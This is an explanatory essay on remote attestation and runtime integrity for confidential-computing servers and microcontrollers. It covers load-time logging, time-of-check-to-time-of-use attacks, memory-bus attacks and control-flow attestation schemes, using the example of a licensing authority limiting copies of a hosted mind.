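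SEV-SNP has no such registers, so designers add a virtual TPM, which is a program that imitates the chip. If it runs in the hypervisor, the operator can forge its contents. It is safer to run it inside the virtual machine, which AMD's design divides into four privilege levels. The virtual TPM can run at the highest level, while the guest kernel runs at a lower one and can't alter the virtual TPM's memory. The launch digest covers the virtual TPM's code, so the verifier can confirm that the right one started.

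Another approach, used by Microsoft's confidential containers, fixes the rules at launch and loads containers later. The customer writes a policy that lists the permitted containers, the hashes of their contents, and the commands they may run. The hypervisor supplies a hash of the policy at launch, and AMD's processor includes that hash in every report, in a field separate from the launch digest. An agent inside the virtual machine refuses any container that the policy doesn't list. The operator could supply a more permissive policy, but its hash would appear in the report. The verifier therefore has to check the policy's hash as well as the launch digest, which covers the agent.

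When several customers share a machine, an ordinary IMA log shows each of them what the others run. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) adapts IMA and Keylime so that a customer sees evidence only about its own container and whatever that container depends on. A licensing authority would need to see everything on the machine, since an unlicensed copy could run in a container of its own.

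All of these logs depend on an uncompromised guest kernel. The TDX registers accept any value that the kernel sends, just as a physical TPM does. *PDRIMA* (2025) argues that an attacker who takes over the kernel can also undermine all the improvements made to IMA over two decades, including versions for containers.

### Taking the decision away from the kernel

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) addresses part of this problem on SEV-SNP by placing a monitor at the highest privilege level, alongside the virtual TPM. Before a file becomes executable, a hook in the guest kernel pauses the operation and sends the monitor a request. The monitor reads the code from memory, hashes it, and looks for a rule that matches the hash, the kind of event and the file's role, such as main program or library. It then logs the result, extends a register in the virtual TPM, and signals to the kernel whether to proceed.

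The hooks cover three ways Linux makes memory executable: starting a program, mapping a library into memory, and changing existing memory from non-executable to executable. Just-in-time compilers and attackers who inject code commonly use the third. By default, PS-UIE refuses that change if the memory has no file behind it, so it blocks both the compilers and the attackers.

A trusted third party, which could be a licensing authority, signs each package of rules. Each package has a version number, which prevents the operator from reinstalling an older one. The authority can also tie the initial package to the register's current value. The monitor then rejects the package if the machine has run anything else since the authority inspected its log.

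This design avoids the problem with the measured-once rule because the monitor checks a file each time it is about to become executable. If version 1 of the host program had a bug, the authority could issue a new package that omits that version. The monitor would then refuse any later attempt to start version 1, and no restart would be needed for this to take effect.

The design still depends on the guest kernel because the hooks remain there. Mao and Chang assume that these hooks send every request faithfully. An attacker who controls the kernel can't change the monitor's rules or edit its log, but can run new code without sending a request. PS-UIE also leaves kernel modules to a separate system.

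The monitor hashes only the executable parts of a file. If the host program stored its limit on copies as a number in a data segment, an operator might be able to raise the limit from 20 to 21 without changing the hash. IMA's hash would change, because it covers the whole file.

The checks slow down loading code. With enforcement on, starting a program with 4 kilobytes of executable code took 1.11 times as long as usual, and starting one with a megabyte took 9.19 times as long. Loading 16 libraries took about two and a half times as long. An optional filter saves time by rejecting files that are certainly not on the list, but every file it doesn't reject still goes through the full check. These delays hardly matter for a host program that starts once and runs for months.

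### Enclaves that add pages

SGX enclaves can also load new code after launch. The first SGX processors did not allow pages to be added to an enclave once it had started. On later processors, the operating system can add a blank page, which the enclave must explicitly accept before using. This prevents the operator from inserting code from outside. The enclave's own code can then copy new instructions into the page and make it executable. MRENCLAVE does not change, because EINIT finalized it at launch.

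If an enclave loads code after launch, a matching MRENCLAVE identifies the program that does the loading. The verifier has to examine that program to learn what else could run. If the loader accepts only files whose hashes are on a built-in list, MRENCLAVE covers the list and so, indirectly, the files. If the loader accepts anything signed with a particular key, MRENCLAVE covers the key but not the files. If it accepts whatever the operator supplies, the verifier learns almost nothing from a match about what the enclave is running now. SGX has no runtime registers for recording code loaded later, although an enclave can keep its own log and put a hash of it in the 64 bytes that a quote reserves for the enclave's data.

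### Forbidding, signing or logging

A verifier can forbid late loading altogether, allow code that a trusted party has signed, or allow anything and inspect the log.

To forbid late loading, the builder of a virtual machine seals its image by turning off kernel modules, making the system disk read-only, and preventing the machine from running files in writable storage. Linux can check each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes, with the top hash on the kernel's command line. With measured direct boot, AMD's launch digest then covers the contents of the whole disk. A launch quote can therefore support the loading claim as well as the launch claim, as long as the kernel enforces the seal.

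The drawback of a fixed image is that every update requires a new image and a fresh launch. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which uses a fixed image, leaves updates to future work. It suggests that both parties approve the new version, release its key only after it passes attestation, and coordinate the end of the old version's authorisation. If the licence allows only twenty copies, running the old and new machines at the same time, even for a minute, could bring the total to twenty-one.

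Allowing signed code suits software that changes often, because the verifier needs only the signer's public key and a signed update causes no false alarm. IMA later gained an appraisal mode, which checks files on the machine itself and can block them from running. However, old versions with known bugs remain validly signed, as with secure boot, and anyone who steals the signing key can approve any code.

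Logging restricts the operator least but creates the most work for the verifier, because someone has to maintain the allowlist, explain each unfamiliar hash, and watch for restarts. The verifier also learns of unapproved code only after it has had a chance to run. That may be enough to deter an operator who would lose a valuable licence, but it is a poor defence against one who needs only one successful copy.

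A sealed image is probably the best choice for the licensing authority. The authority has to approve each version of the host program anyway, and a program with one job has little need for plug-ins. The developers would have to compile its numerical routines in advance instead of generating them as it runs. A log would still be useful as a check on the seal. It should stop growing once the sealed machine has finished starting up, so a single new entry would be enough reason to send an inspector.

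## Checking that measured code has not changed since

A launch quote and a load-time log record what the machine hashed at particular moments. The memory claim is about the code the processor is executing now. The time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap is the interval between those moments and now.

An attacker can use this gap in three ways:

- Before loading: a file changes after the machine hashes it but before the machine loads it.
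- In memory: the right code loads, and someone alters it while it runs.
- Between checks: someone alters the code after one check and restores it before the next.

### A file that changes before it loads

IMA hashes a whole file before Linux runs it. Linux usually keeps the file's contents in spare memory, so the program runs from the same bytes that IMA hashed. If the file is too large, or if other programs need the space, Linux discards parts of the copy in memory and later rereads them from disk, but IMA doesn't hash them again.

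Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture*, tested what a dishonest disk could do with that repeat reading. They simulated a disk that supplies the approved file at first and an altered one afterwards, and attached it to a virtual machine with 512 megabytes of memory. IMA was set to block altered files. How much the disk could change depended on how short of memory the machine was:

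- A 1-megabyte program that began work immediately ran unaltered, since Linux had no reason to read it twice.
- With a 768-megabyte program, the disk replaced all but 14 of the 201,216 pages of test data.
- A 64-megabyte program waited two minutes while another program used up memory. The disk changed none of its test data when the other program took 1 megabyte, and about 64% when it took 256 megabytes.
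- When the 1-megabyte program ran again after Linux had dropped it from memory, the disk changed all of its test data.

IMA detected nothing in any of these tests. Bohling and colleagues accept that IMA's designers never meant it to withstand a malicious disk, and that the attack mostly suits machines with little memory. Neither point should reassure a licensing authority much, because the operator owns the disks and a host program that shares a machine with a very large mind may well be short of memory.

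Linux can detect changes made after measurement by checking each block every time it reads it. Chrome OS does this for its system disk, and Android does it for individual files. The sealed image that would suit a licensed machine already includes this check. Authenticated disk encryption also works, because a disk without the key can't produce altered data that decrypts properly.

### Code that changes in memory

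Checking every block as it arrives does not detect changes to code that has already loaded. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* with a small login program. They let the machine measure and load it, then changed the instruction in memory that acts on the result of the password comparison. The program now accepted any wrong password, while the TPM still held the correct measurement. After they reversed the change, even a fresh hash of the program in memory would not have revealed it. A host program presumably has a similar instruction that decides whether a twenty-first copy may start.

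Operating systems try to prevent changes to measured code by making code pages read-only. The permissions are stored in page tables, which also map a program's addresses to physical memory. The kernel controls these tables, so an attacker who can edit them through a kernel bug can get around the protection. Bratus and colleagues did this in three ways, one of which didn't touch any of the victim program's data structures. Effective write protection therefore has to be enforced by something the kernel can't override.

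Their prototype put the enforcement in Xen, a hypervisor that handles every change to its guests' page tables. When a measured program loads, the guest kernel reports to Xen which pages contain its code. Xen monitors for any change that would make those pages writable or direct the program to different pages. If it detects one, it alerts a privileged virtual machine, which extends the guest's virtual TPM register with a random number.

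In the toy formula from the account of measured boot, if the register holds 229 and the random number is 514, the new value is 613, the last three digits of 31 × 229 + 514 = 7,613. The next quote will contain 613 even if the attacker has restored the original code by then. With a real hash function, only a restart would remove the random number's effect on the register.

Bratus and colleagues also considered hashing the code again after every change, which would have told the verifier what the new code was. They chose the random number because it is faster, and one sign of tampering is enough to reject a machine. The prototype detected all three of their attacks, with a slowdown they call almost negligible. It did not cover direct writes to memory by devices, or code that the system moves to disk to free up space. It also does not detect attacks that alter no code.

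A licensing authority couldn't rely on a trap in the operator's own hypervisor. On SEV-SNP, the trap could instead run inside the virtual machine at the highest privilege level, where PS-UIE puts its monitor. That monitor already makes memory executable only if the code comes from an approved file. If it also stopped the guest kernel from writing to the host program's code pages, an attacker limited to software would find it hard to add or change code.

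### Repeated hashing

A simpler approach is to rehash the code in memory from time to time, which needs no trap. *PDRIMA* does this for programs in the protected area of the Arm processors found in phones and small devices. When a program makes a monitored call and enough time has passed since the last check, the system rehashes the program's unchanging parts. If the hash is wrong, the system blocks the call or raises an alarm. The design explicitly excludes attacks on the time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap, so it is meant to detect tampering that persists.

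These checks usually can't use the hash of the file on disk as a reference value, because loading a program changes some of the addresses inside it, and many systems load it at a different location each time. *PDRIMA* records a baseline hash when the code loads and compares later hashes with it. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues have the verifier keep a trusted copy of each file and repeat the loading process to calculate what memory should contain. This takes more work but, unlike a baseline hash, doesn't assume that memory was clean when the code loaded.

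According to Kovah and colleagues, to escape a check every time, an attacker must know when it is about to start, have somewhere unmeasured to hide, and be able to return soon after it ends. An attacker who lacks any of these risks being caught.

Random timing is meant to keep the attacker from knowing when a check will come. Suppose the authority checks a machine once an hour at a random moment, and the operator alters the host program for 6 minutes within that hour. The check catches the change with probability 6/60, or 10%. If the operator does this in ten different hours, the authority has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of catching at least one change. If the checks always come on the hour, the operator can make the change at five past and undo it at eleven past without being detected.

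A predictable schedule can still work if the checks are closer together than the shortest change that would be useful to the operator, but useful changes can be very short. Copying a 1-terabyte mind at 2 gigabytes a second would take 500 seconds, and a random hourly check would catch a change of that length about 14% of the time. But an operator who only wants to skip the licence check might alter one instruction for a second, start the twenty-first copy and restore the instruction. The chance of detection is then 1 in 3,600, and the extra copy keeps running under approved code. Repeated hashing is a reasonable deterrent to long or frequent tampering, but a poor one to a single brief change.

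More frequent checks use more processor time. On the office computers that Kovah and colleagues tested, a check took about a ninth of a second. Checking every two minutes had no noticeable effect on performance. Checking every two seconds reduced processor performance by 4.8% and still left nearly two seconds between checks.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) calculates what it would take to leave malware no usable interval between checks. Its example is a cheap microcontroller, a tiny computer of the kind found in sensors, which needs 3.6 million processor cycles to hash 4 kilobytes of code. If malware could arrive, do its work and erase itself within 1 million cycles, the device's real program could run for at most 1 million cycles between checks. That is 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22% of the time, with checking taking up the rest.

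Random timing also fails if the attacker can tell when a check is about to start. Malware can wait for a request to arrive over the network and erase itself before the hashing starts. Kovah and colleagues doubt that a self-checking program can ever fully prevent this when the attacker has the same privileges, because the attacker can intercept the program just before the check begins. A checker outside the attacker's reach, such as a more privileged monitor, can start without warning. The authority would therefore have to let a protected monitor choose when to check, because the operator can see any request the authority sends.

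### RATA: recording the last change

In Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance (RATA), De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon add a small circuit that records when a microcontroller's program memory last changed. The verifier can then learn about changes made between checks without observing them as they happen.

The version for devices with a reliable clock works as follows:

1. The circuit watches the signals that the processor and other components use to write to memory.
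2. When anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved location.
3. No software can write to that location. An attempt to do so resets the device.
4. When the verifier asks for evidence, the device calculates a keyed hash over the program memory, including the stored time.
5. The verifier checks the code and confirms that the last change was no later than the last update it authorised.

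Malware can't erase itself undetected, because erasing code is also a write to memory, which updates the record. Reprogramming the device through a cable requires a restart, which also updates the record.

Many cheap devices have no trustworthy clock, so another version of RATA stores one of the verifier's random numbers instead of the time. Suppose the verifier sends 51 on Monday, in the first check after an update, and the circuit stores it. On Tuesday the verifier sends 83. The code has not changed, so the device still reports 51. On Wednesday, malware arrives and then erases itself. When the verifier sends 26 on Thursday, the circuit replaces 51 with 26, and the verifier learns that the code changed after Tuesday's check. The device must confirm that each request comes from the verifier, because otherwise the malware could send 51 again and restore the old record.

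De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon prove both versions secure under a definition stated as a game. The verifier picks a starting time. The attacker, who controls all of the device's software, wins by producing evidence that the verifier accepts even though the program memory differed from the approved code at some moment after that time. If the underlying attestation scheme is secure, an attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of winning. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the circuit follows the rules the proof relies on. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware.

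The circuit adds little hardware. Counting the parts that perform attestation, the version with a clock needs 1.4% more logic elements and 1.4% more registers than the unmodified processor. The version without a clock needs 3.8% and 4.8% more. Neither slows the device down, and both can make attestation faster. If the record shows no change since the last full check, the device can hash just the 32-byte record instead of all its code, which is about ten times as fast for 4 kilobytes of code.

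RATA would suit a licensing authority because it would reveal a change to the licence check even if the change lasted only one second. However, it is designed for devices with at most 64 kilobytes of memory, which run code only from one fixed region. A server, by contrast, moves code around, runs many programs at once, and can turn ordinary memory into executable memory. The quotes that AMD's and Intel's processors sign have no field for the last time code changed. The closest substitute on today's servers is probably a trap that permanently marks a register, as in the Xen prototype.

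### Memory that changes during the check

Hashing also takes time, and memory can change before it finishes. At 2 gigabytes a second, a machine needs 500 seconds to hash 1 terabyte. If rogue code is in the second half of memory when hashing begins, it can copy itself into the first half once that half has been hashed, after 250 seconds, and restore the second half to its proper contents. The final hash then matches the reference value, although the rogue code was present throughout.

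*Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, by Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, defines a result R as consistent with memory at time t when R = F(Mₜ), where F is the hash function and Mₜ is the content of memory at time t. The hash in the example isn't consistent with memory at any time, because memory as a whole never had the contents that were hashed.

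The usual way to achieve consistency is to lock memory, which means making it temporarily read-only. Carpent and colleagues compare several ways of doing this, against code that moves during the hashing and code that simply erases itself once the hashing starts:

| Method | When the hash describes memory | Catches code that moves | Catches code that erases itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Possibly never | No | No |
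| Lock everything until hashing ends | From start to end | Yes | Yes |
| Lock everything, then release each block after hashing it | At the start | Yes | Yes |
| Lock each block when hashing reaches it, then release everything at the end | At the end | Yes | No |
| Lock and copy everything, then hash the copy | While copying | Yes | Yes |

Locking each block only when the hashing reaches it gives an accurate hash of memory as it stands at the end, but rogue code may be gone by then. Locking all the blocks at the start and releasing each one after it is hashed avoids this, and keeps a block locked for only half the hashing time on average, which would be 250 seconds for a terabyte. In tests on a small computer board, copying the memory and hashing the copy took about 8% longer than hashing without a lock. Copying freed the original memory much sooner, but it requires as much spare memory as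 the data being checked.

None of these methods is attractive for measuring the whole memory of a machine that is running a mind. A mind presumably changes its stored state all the time, so locking the memory would pause at least part of the mind. Copying the memory would need a second terabyte and would create another copy of the mind, though not a running one. Most of the measurement would also have no reference value to compare against, because nobody can say in advance what the mind's state should be.

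The authority can avoid most of this by hashing only the code. If the host program has 100 megabytes of code, hashing it at the same speed takes a twentieth of a second, and locking the code causes no disruption because it isn't supposed to change. This is safe only if the processor can't execute anything in the unhashed memory. Otherwise an attacker can hide code there, as Kovah and colleagues describe.

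### An operator who controls the memory hardware

All of these defences assume that the processor reads back from memory what it last wrote there. An operator with physical access to the hardware may be able to break that assumption. Zeitouni, Dessouky and colleagues (2017) defeated several recent attestation schemes by using physical access to a device's code memory to present harmless code for attestation and run malicious code instead. Their own design attests both the code and its execution, and is meant to withstand such an attacker.

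Servers have the same weakness on a larger scale. In the Battering RAM attack, reported by The Hacker News (2025), a cheap device on the memory connection behaves normally when the machine checks its memory at boot and interferes later. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven, where part of the team works, said the new attack showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

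Battering RAM works only with DDR4, an older type of server memory. DDRop, which drops chosen writes, actively interferes with the newer DDR5. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack of its kind to do so. It works because the affected Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory without guaranteeing freshness, so they can't detect whether the data they read is the latest version. According to the article, the designers left out that guarantee so that encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

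De Meulemeester and colleagues used a device with $159 worth of parts to forge TDX attestation reports. They replaced the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of an approved one, and the processor signed the false measurement as usual. TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory protection, which prevents tampering with other people's virtual machines, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own. A licensing authority has to guard against this case because the operator owns the virtual machine.

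Some attacks on memory protection use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one on SEV-SNP in which the chip's security processor passes its start-up checks although critical memory protections were never set up.

Chipmakers have mostly treated physical attacks as outside their responsibility. When Battering RAM appeared, SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD did not seem concerned, because the attack requires physical access to the machine. The DDRop team notified both companies before publishing in September 2026. In response to the objection that physical access is unrealistic, the team says that confidential computing promises protection even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. That is a good reply when the customer distrusts the provider, and it is stronger when the operator under inspection controls access to the building.

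An inspector who opens the case could find a device like this, since it sits between the processor and a memory module. But an operator can install one in minutes and might remove it before an announced visit. The authority then faces the same problem as with hourly hashing, and surprise visits help only in proportion to how long the device stays in place. The tamper-evident hardware that Ansari recommends would do better because, like RATA's record, it would reveal a change even after someone had undone it.

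## Recording the path a running program takes

Even perfect protection of code in memory would not establish which path a program took, because a code-reuse attack changes only the order in which approved instructions run.

### Approved instructions in the wrong order

When one function calls another, the program saves a return address, where the processor will resume afterwards. This address is usually on the stack, an area of memory that the program writes to constantly, so making code read-only doesn't protect it. Programs also store function pointers, which are the addresses of functions to call later. If a program copies an input into a space too short for it, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may hold one of these addresses.

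Attackers can chain many such diversions together. As Ammar and colleagues explain in their survey of runtime defences, return-oriented programming strings together short fragments of existing code that each end in a return instruction. Jump-oriented programming does the same with fragments that end in an indirect jump or call, whose destination the program looks up as it runs. In a large enough program, such chains can carry out any computation.

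A control-flow graph shows the paths a program may legitimately take. *Control-Flow Attestation* (Sha, Shepherd and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 31 schemes, defines it as a directed graph G = (V, E). Each vertex in V is a basic block, a sequence of instructions that the processor enters only at the first and leaves only at the last. Each edge (vᵢ, vⱼ) in E is a permitted transfer from the end of block vᵢ to the start of block vⱼ.

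Suppose the part of the host program that handles requests for a new copy has five blocks:

| Block | What it does | Where it may lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether fewer than twenty copies are running | 2 or 4 |
| 2 | Loads one part of the mind file | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Starts the mind | 5 |
| 4 | Refuses the request | 5 |
| 5 | Sends a reply and finishes | – |

Block 1 is a branch, and block 2 is a loop that repeats until the whole file has loaded. Suppose that block 4 copies the requester's name into an error message without checking its length. If an operator sends a name long enough to overwrite the return address, block 4 can lead to block 2 instead of block 5, and the machine starts the twenty-first copy after refusing it. The code hasn't changed, but the program has gone from block 4 to block 2, and the graph has no edge between them in that direction.

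An accurate graph is hard to draw for real programs, mainly because of indirect jumps and calls. A tool that analyses the code without running it may miss some destinations, and the verifier would then reject legitimate runs. It may also allow too many destinations, which an attacker could exploit. Recording test runs finds only the edges those tests used.

### Blocking a jump or reporting it

Control-flow integrity checks the program's path on the machine itself. Before each indirect jump, call or return, the program or the processor compares the destination with a policy derived from the control-flow graph, and normally stops the program if the destination isn't allowed. Control-flow attestation sends signed evidence of the path to a remote verifier, which evaluates it. Ammar and colleagues compare control-flow integrity to secure boot, and control-flow attestation to attestation at boot.

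Control-flow integrity has the advantage of acting before harm is done. For a licensing authority, that could mean preventing a twenty-first copy rather than learning of it afterwards. Because a compiler typically builds the checks into the program, a launch measurement already shows that they are there.

However, the policies are usually looser than the graph. A simple policy might let a function return to any place that calls it, rather than only to the place that made the current call. If an attacker exploits this, the machine has no record of it to send to the authority. Attestation can preserve the evidence, though a compromised machine may not send it. The authority can treat missing evidence as a failure, but it then won't learn what went wrong. Some newer designs, which Ammar and colleagues classify as runtime auditing, also guarantee that the evidence arrives.

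### From challenge to signed report

A typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random number and, in many designs, an input for the program to process.
2. A protected part of the machine hashes the program's code and starts it.
3. As the program runs, extra instructions or hardware record its jumps, calls and returns.
4. The record, or a hash of it, goes into storage that the program can't alter.
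5. When the program finishes, the protected part signs the record together with the random number.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then judges the path.

A compiler usually inserts the extra instructions, which are called instrumentation. They can be trusted only if the code stays unchanged in memory, because an attacker who could edit the program could remove them.

The procedure suits devices that do short jobs on command. Yadav (2026), in *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation*, gives the examples of a syringe pump that must prove it delivered the right dose and a robot arm that must prove it completed a movement. A host program may run for months, so its machine would have to send partial reports before the program finishes.

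### Hashing a path

The most compact record of a path is a single hash. The recorder starts from a fixed value h₀ and updates the hash at each block:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || nodeᵢ)

This is the TPM's extend operation, with block identifiers in place of file hashes. The toy formula from the account of measured boot, new = (31 × old + m) mod 1000, gives these results for the host program, starting from 0:

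| What happened | Blocks | Final hash |
|---|---|---|
| Request refused | 1, 4, 5 | 90 |
| Request accepted, file in one part | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 811 |
| Request accepted, file in two parts | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 123 |
| Request accepted, file in three parts | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 795 |
| Hijacked after refusal, file in one part | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 705 |

The hijacked run ends at 705, which matches no legitimate path. But the three accepted requests each have a different hash, although the program behaved properly every time. If a mind file can have up to a million parts, the verifier needs a million reference values for this one loop.

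The usual remedy is to record loops separately. In a simplified version, the main hash skips the loop and covers only blocks 1, 3 and 5, which gives 59 however many parts the file has. A second record contains the hash of one pass through the loop, which is 2, and the number of passes. The verifier now needs only two main hashes, 59 for an accepted request and 90 for a refused one, and can judge the number of passes separately. The hijacked run is still detectable because its main hash, 733, matches neither.

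### One hash or a full log

Counting loops separately doesn't reduce the number of paths created by branches. A program with 30 two-way branches in a row has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible paths, each with its own hash. A verifier that receives an unfamiliar hash can run its own copy of the program on the same input and compare the hashes. This is reasonable for a syringe pump, but for a host program the authority might have to run the mind again, which would create the kind of extra copy the check is meant to rule out.

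Yadav lists further cases where a hash is not enough. The verifier may not know how many times a loop should repeat, and a program may take different paths on the same input if it has several threads or routines that outside events can trigger at any moment. A full log lets the verifier reconstruct the run step by step. The machine can keep the log in unprotected memory if it stores a hash of the log somewhere safe.

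The difficulty is the size of the log. Suppose a processor makes 100 million jumps a second and records an 8-byte destination for each. The log then grows by 800 megabytes a second, or about 69 terabytes a day. If every jump were a two-way branch and the log stored only one bit for each, it would still grow by 12.5 megabytes a second, or about a terabyte a day.

The assumed rate is reasonable. One of Yadav's test programs, which counts prime numbers, executes 1.6 billion jumps, calls and returns in less than 35 seconds, or more than 45 million a second, on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer.

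A reader of a detailed log may also infer what the program was working on, since the branches it takes depend on its data. An authority that collected such a log from a program hosting a mind might learn something about that mind's private activity.

### C-FLAT and Tiny-CFA

Control-flow attestation began with C-FLAT in 2016. C-FLAT uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the machine into a normal world and a secure world that ordinary software can't reach. The program runs in the normal world, and at every jump, call and return, its instrumentation switches to the secure world, which updates a hash of the path and switches back. C-FLAT records loops separately, much as in the simplified example.

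Its designers tested it with a syringe pump program on a Raspberry Pi 2, and recording added a couple of seconds. According to Yadav, a round trip to the secure world took around 40 microseconds, which is tolerable for a program that makes a few thousand jumps.

C-FLAT's method is impractical for larger programs. Yadav counted how often it would switch worlds in 15 standard test programs for embedded devices. The program that counts primes would switch 1.6 billion times. On Yadav's Raspberry Pi 3, where a round trip took 190 microseconds, the switching alone would take about 85 hours.

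OAT, a later system, appears to add much less overhead, with an average slowdown of 2.7% on five embedded programs. But it records only the operations that a developer has marked, so an attack elsewhere in the program might leave no trace. The marked operations in those tests each contained fewer than a thousand recorded events. Yadav also tried recording a random sample of function calls, but even with a 1% sample, some programs slowed down by as much as 12,000%.

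Many microcontrollers are too simple to have a secure world like the one C-FLAT relies on. According to *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026), Tiny-CFA works on small devices by building on APEX, a technique for proving that a remote device ran a particular piece of code. Tiny-CFA has the program write its path log as part of its output, so the proof also covers the log.

### Recording a whole program

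Yadav's own system, BLAST, records the whole path and avoids most of the switching. It writes the log to the program's own memory and divides the space in half. When one half fills, the secure world hashes it while the program keeps writing to the other.

A log in the program's own memory needs protection from the program. BLAST therefore adds a check after every instruction that writes to memory, and stops the program if the write landed in the log. The check comes after the write because a hijacked program could jump past one placed before it.

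BLAST also writes fewer log entries. It uses a method Ball and Larus devised for measuring program performance, in which each loop-free route through a function has its own number. Suppose a function has two branches in a row. Going right at the first adds 2 to a running total, going right at the second adds 1, and going left adds nothing. The total at the end is 0, 1, 2 or 3, one value for each of the four routes. The program keeps the total in a processor register and logs it only when the function ends, calls another function or repeats a loop. This produced up to seven times fewer entries than C-FLAT's method would have.

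BLAST can also compress the log by naming repeated sequences. If X stands for b c, the log a b c d b c becomes a X d X, and X can itself become part of a longer named sequence. Yadav reports that this reduced logs of a few hundred megabytes to a few hundred bytes. More repetitive paths compress better, so the log of a host program that applies the same numerical routine to every simulated neuron might compress very well.

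On the Raspberry Pi 3, the test programs took an average of 67% longer to run with BLAST. That is much better than 85 hours, but a machine slowed this much does only about 60% of the work it did before. An operator would notice the loss of income, and the authority would need to justify that loss.

BLAST's prototype also assumes that the operating system has not been compromised. Yadav shows that an attacker who controls the operating system can undermine the recording, for example by turning off the protection against injected code or changing a program's saved state while it is paused. A second system, SULFUR, defends against such attacks with a modified operating system and a small trusted monitor that approves changes to sensitive settings. It also uses a feature of 64-bit Arm processors to block the kernel from accessing the log. These defences add 1.94% to the overhead of recording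 on ordinary Linux.

### ScaRR: reports from larger systems

ScaRR was the first design meant for complex software such as cloud services. Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues (2018), in *ScaRR*, cut the path into short segments at checkpoints, which include the start and end of each thread, calls to the operating system or to a library, and the top of each loop. Each record consists of three items:

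(starting checkpoint, ending checkpoint, hash of the jumps between them)

Dividing the path at checkpoints keeps the number of reference values manageable. If ten two-way branches come before a checkpoint and ten after it, the whole path has about a million variants (2²⁰), but each segment has only 1,024. The machine sends a partial report whenever it has collected a set number of records, so the verifier can detect an attack while the program is still running. This makes the method better suited to a host program than one hash at the end. Each report has a serial number and an authentication code that also covers the verifier's random number, so the verifier would notice a missing report.

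Toffalini and colleagues tested ScaRR on an ordinary Linux machine with an Intel i7 processor, running a standard set of demanding programs. It produced between 250,000 and just over 400,000 records a second. A million records took up about 80 megabytes, so the machine would send roughly 20 to 32 megabytes a second. The compression methods they tried cut this by more than 95% on average.

ScaRR relies on the operating system's kernel to keep the records. Its designers considered moving them into an SGX enclave, but found that constantly entering and leaving the enclave added even more overhead than calling the kernel. ScaRR also excludes programs that load or generate code as they run. This exclusion would matter little on a sealed machine, which already forbids late loading.

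The constant calls to the kernel still take a lot of time. Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu (2024), in *On Bridging the Gap between Control Flow Integrity and Attestation Schemes*, put the average slowdown of ReCFA, a later design for complex software, at 42.3%, and consider ScaRR even slower. They also object that a machine running several monitored programs could use much of its network bandwidth to send reports.

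### CFA+ and RunPBA: features already in processors

The same team's design, CFA+, logs any violations it detects but not the path itself. It uses Branch Target Identification, a feature of recent Arm processors that allows indirect jumps, calls and returns to land only on marked instructions. If one lands anywhere else, the processor raises an error.

These marks alone offer limited protection, because every place a function may return to has one. A hijacked function in the host program could still return to the point just after the licence check.

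CFA+ narrows the choice by keeping a running value in a reserved register. Each call in the program has its own identifier, which the program XORs into the register before the call and again after it. XOR is an operation on binary numbers that cancels out when applied twice with the same number. Suppose the main program makes a call with identifier 5, and the called function makes another with identifier 9. The register holds 5 XOR 9 = 12 during the inner call and 12 XOR 9 = 5 after it ends.

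The program also disguises return addresses by XORing them with the register's value. If the register holds 12, the program stores a return address of 200 as 200 XOR 12 = 196. An attacker who overwrites this with 300 sends the program to 300 XOR 12 = 288. That address probably has no mark, in which case the processor raises an error. An attacker who has worked out the register's value could write 288 to reach 300, but the program would then cancel the wrong identifier, leaving a value in the register that is unlikely to fit that position in the program.

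When the verifier asks for evidence, the machine signs any recorded violations, along with the reserved registers and the program's current position. The verifier then checks whether any legitimate chain of calls could have produced those values. Because finished calls cancel out, the evidence shows that the program is at a point it could legitimately have reached, but not the path it took.

The advantage of CFA+ is speed, as it slowed the tested programs by 1.5% on average and the web server nginx by 2.7%. It also made the programs about 22% larger. Ammar and colleagues ran these tests on an Arm server that lacked the marking feature, so they used an emulator to supply it. They expect CFA+ to run faster on hardware that has the feature. CFA+ depends on a trusted operating system kernel, and the prototype handles only programs written in C.

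*RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to microcontrollers. It combines the marks that CFA+ uses with another Arm feature, pointer authentication. With pointer authentication, a function calculates a 32-bit code from its return address and a secret key when it starts, and checks the code before it returns. If an attacker has changed the address, the code no longer matches and the processor raises an error.

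RunPBA adds a way to report that error to a verifier. The secure part of the chip halts the normal software, stores details of the fault and marks the device as compromised in its next signed report. To test this, Cirne and colleagues wrote two attacks that printed a secret from memory and then let the program resume normally. Both succeeded without the protection, but with RunPBA on, the processor raised an error before either could finish.

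On a board with a Cortex-M85 processor, the two features slowed one set of test programs by 1.1% and another by 4.7%, but a program that constantly called itself ran 28% slower. The board didn't support the secure software that RunPBA needs, so the team tested the complete system only on a simulated chip.

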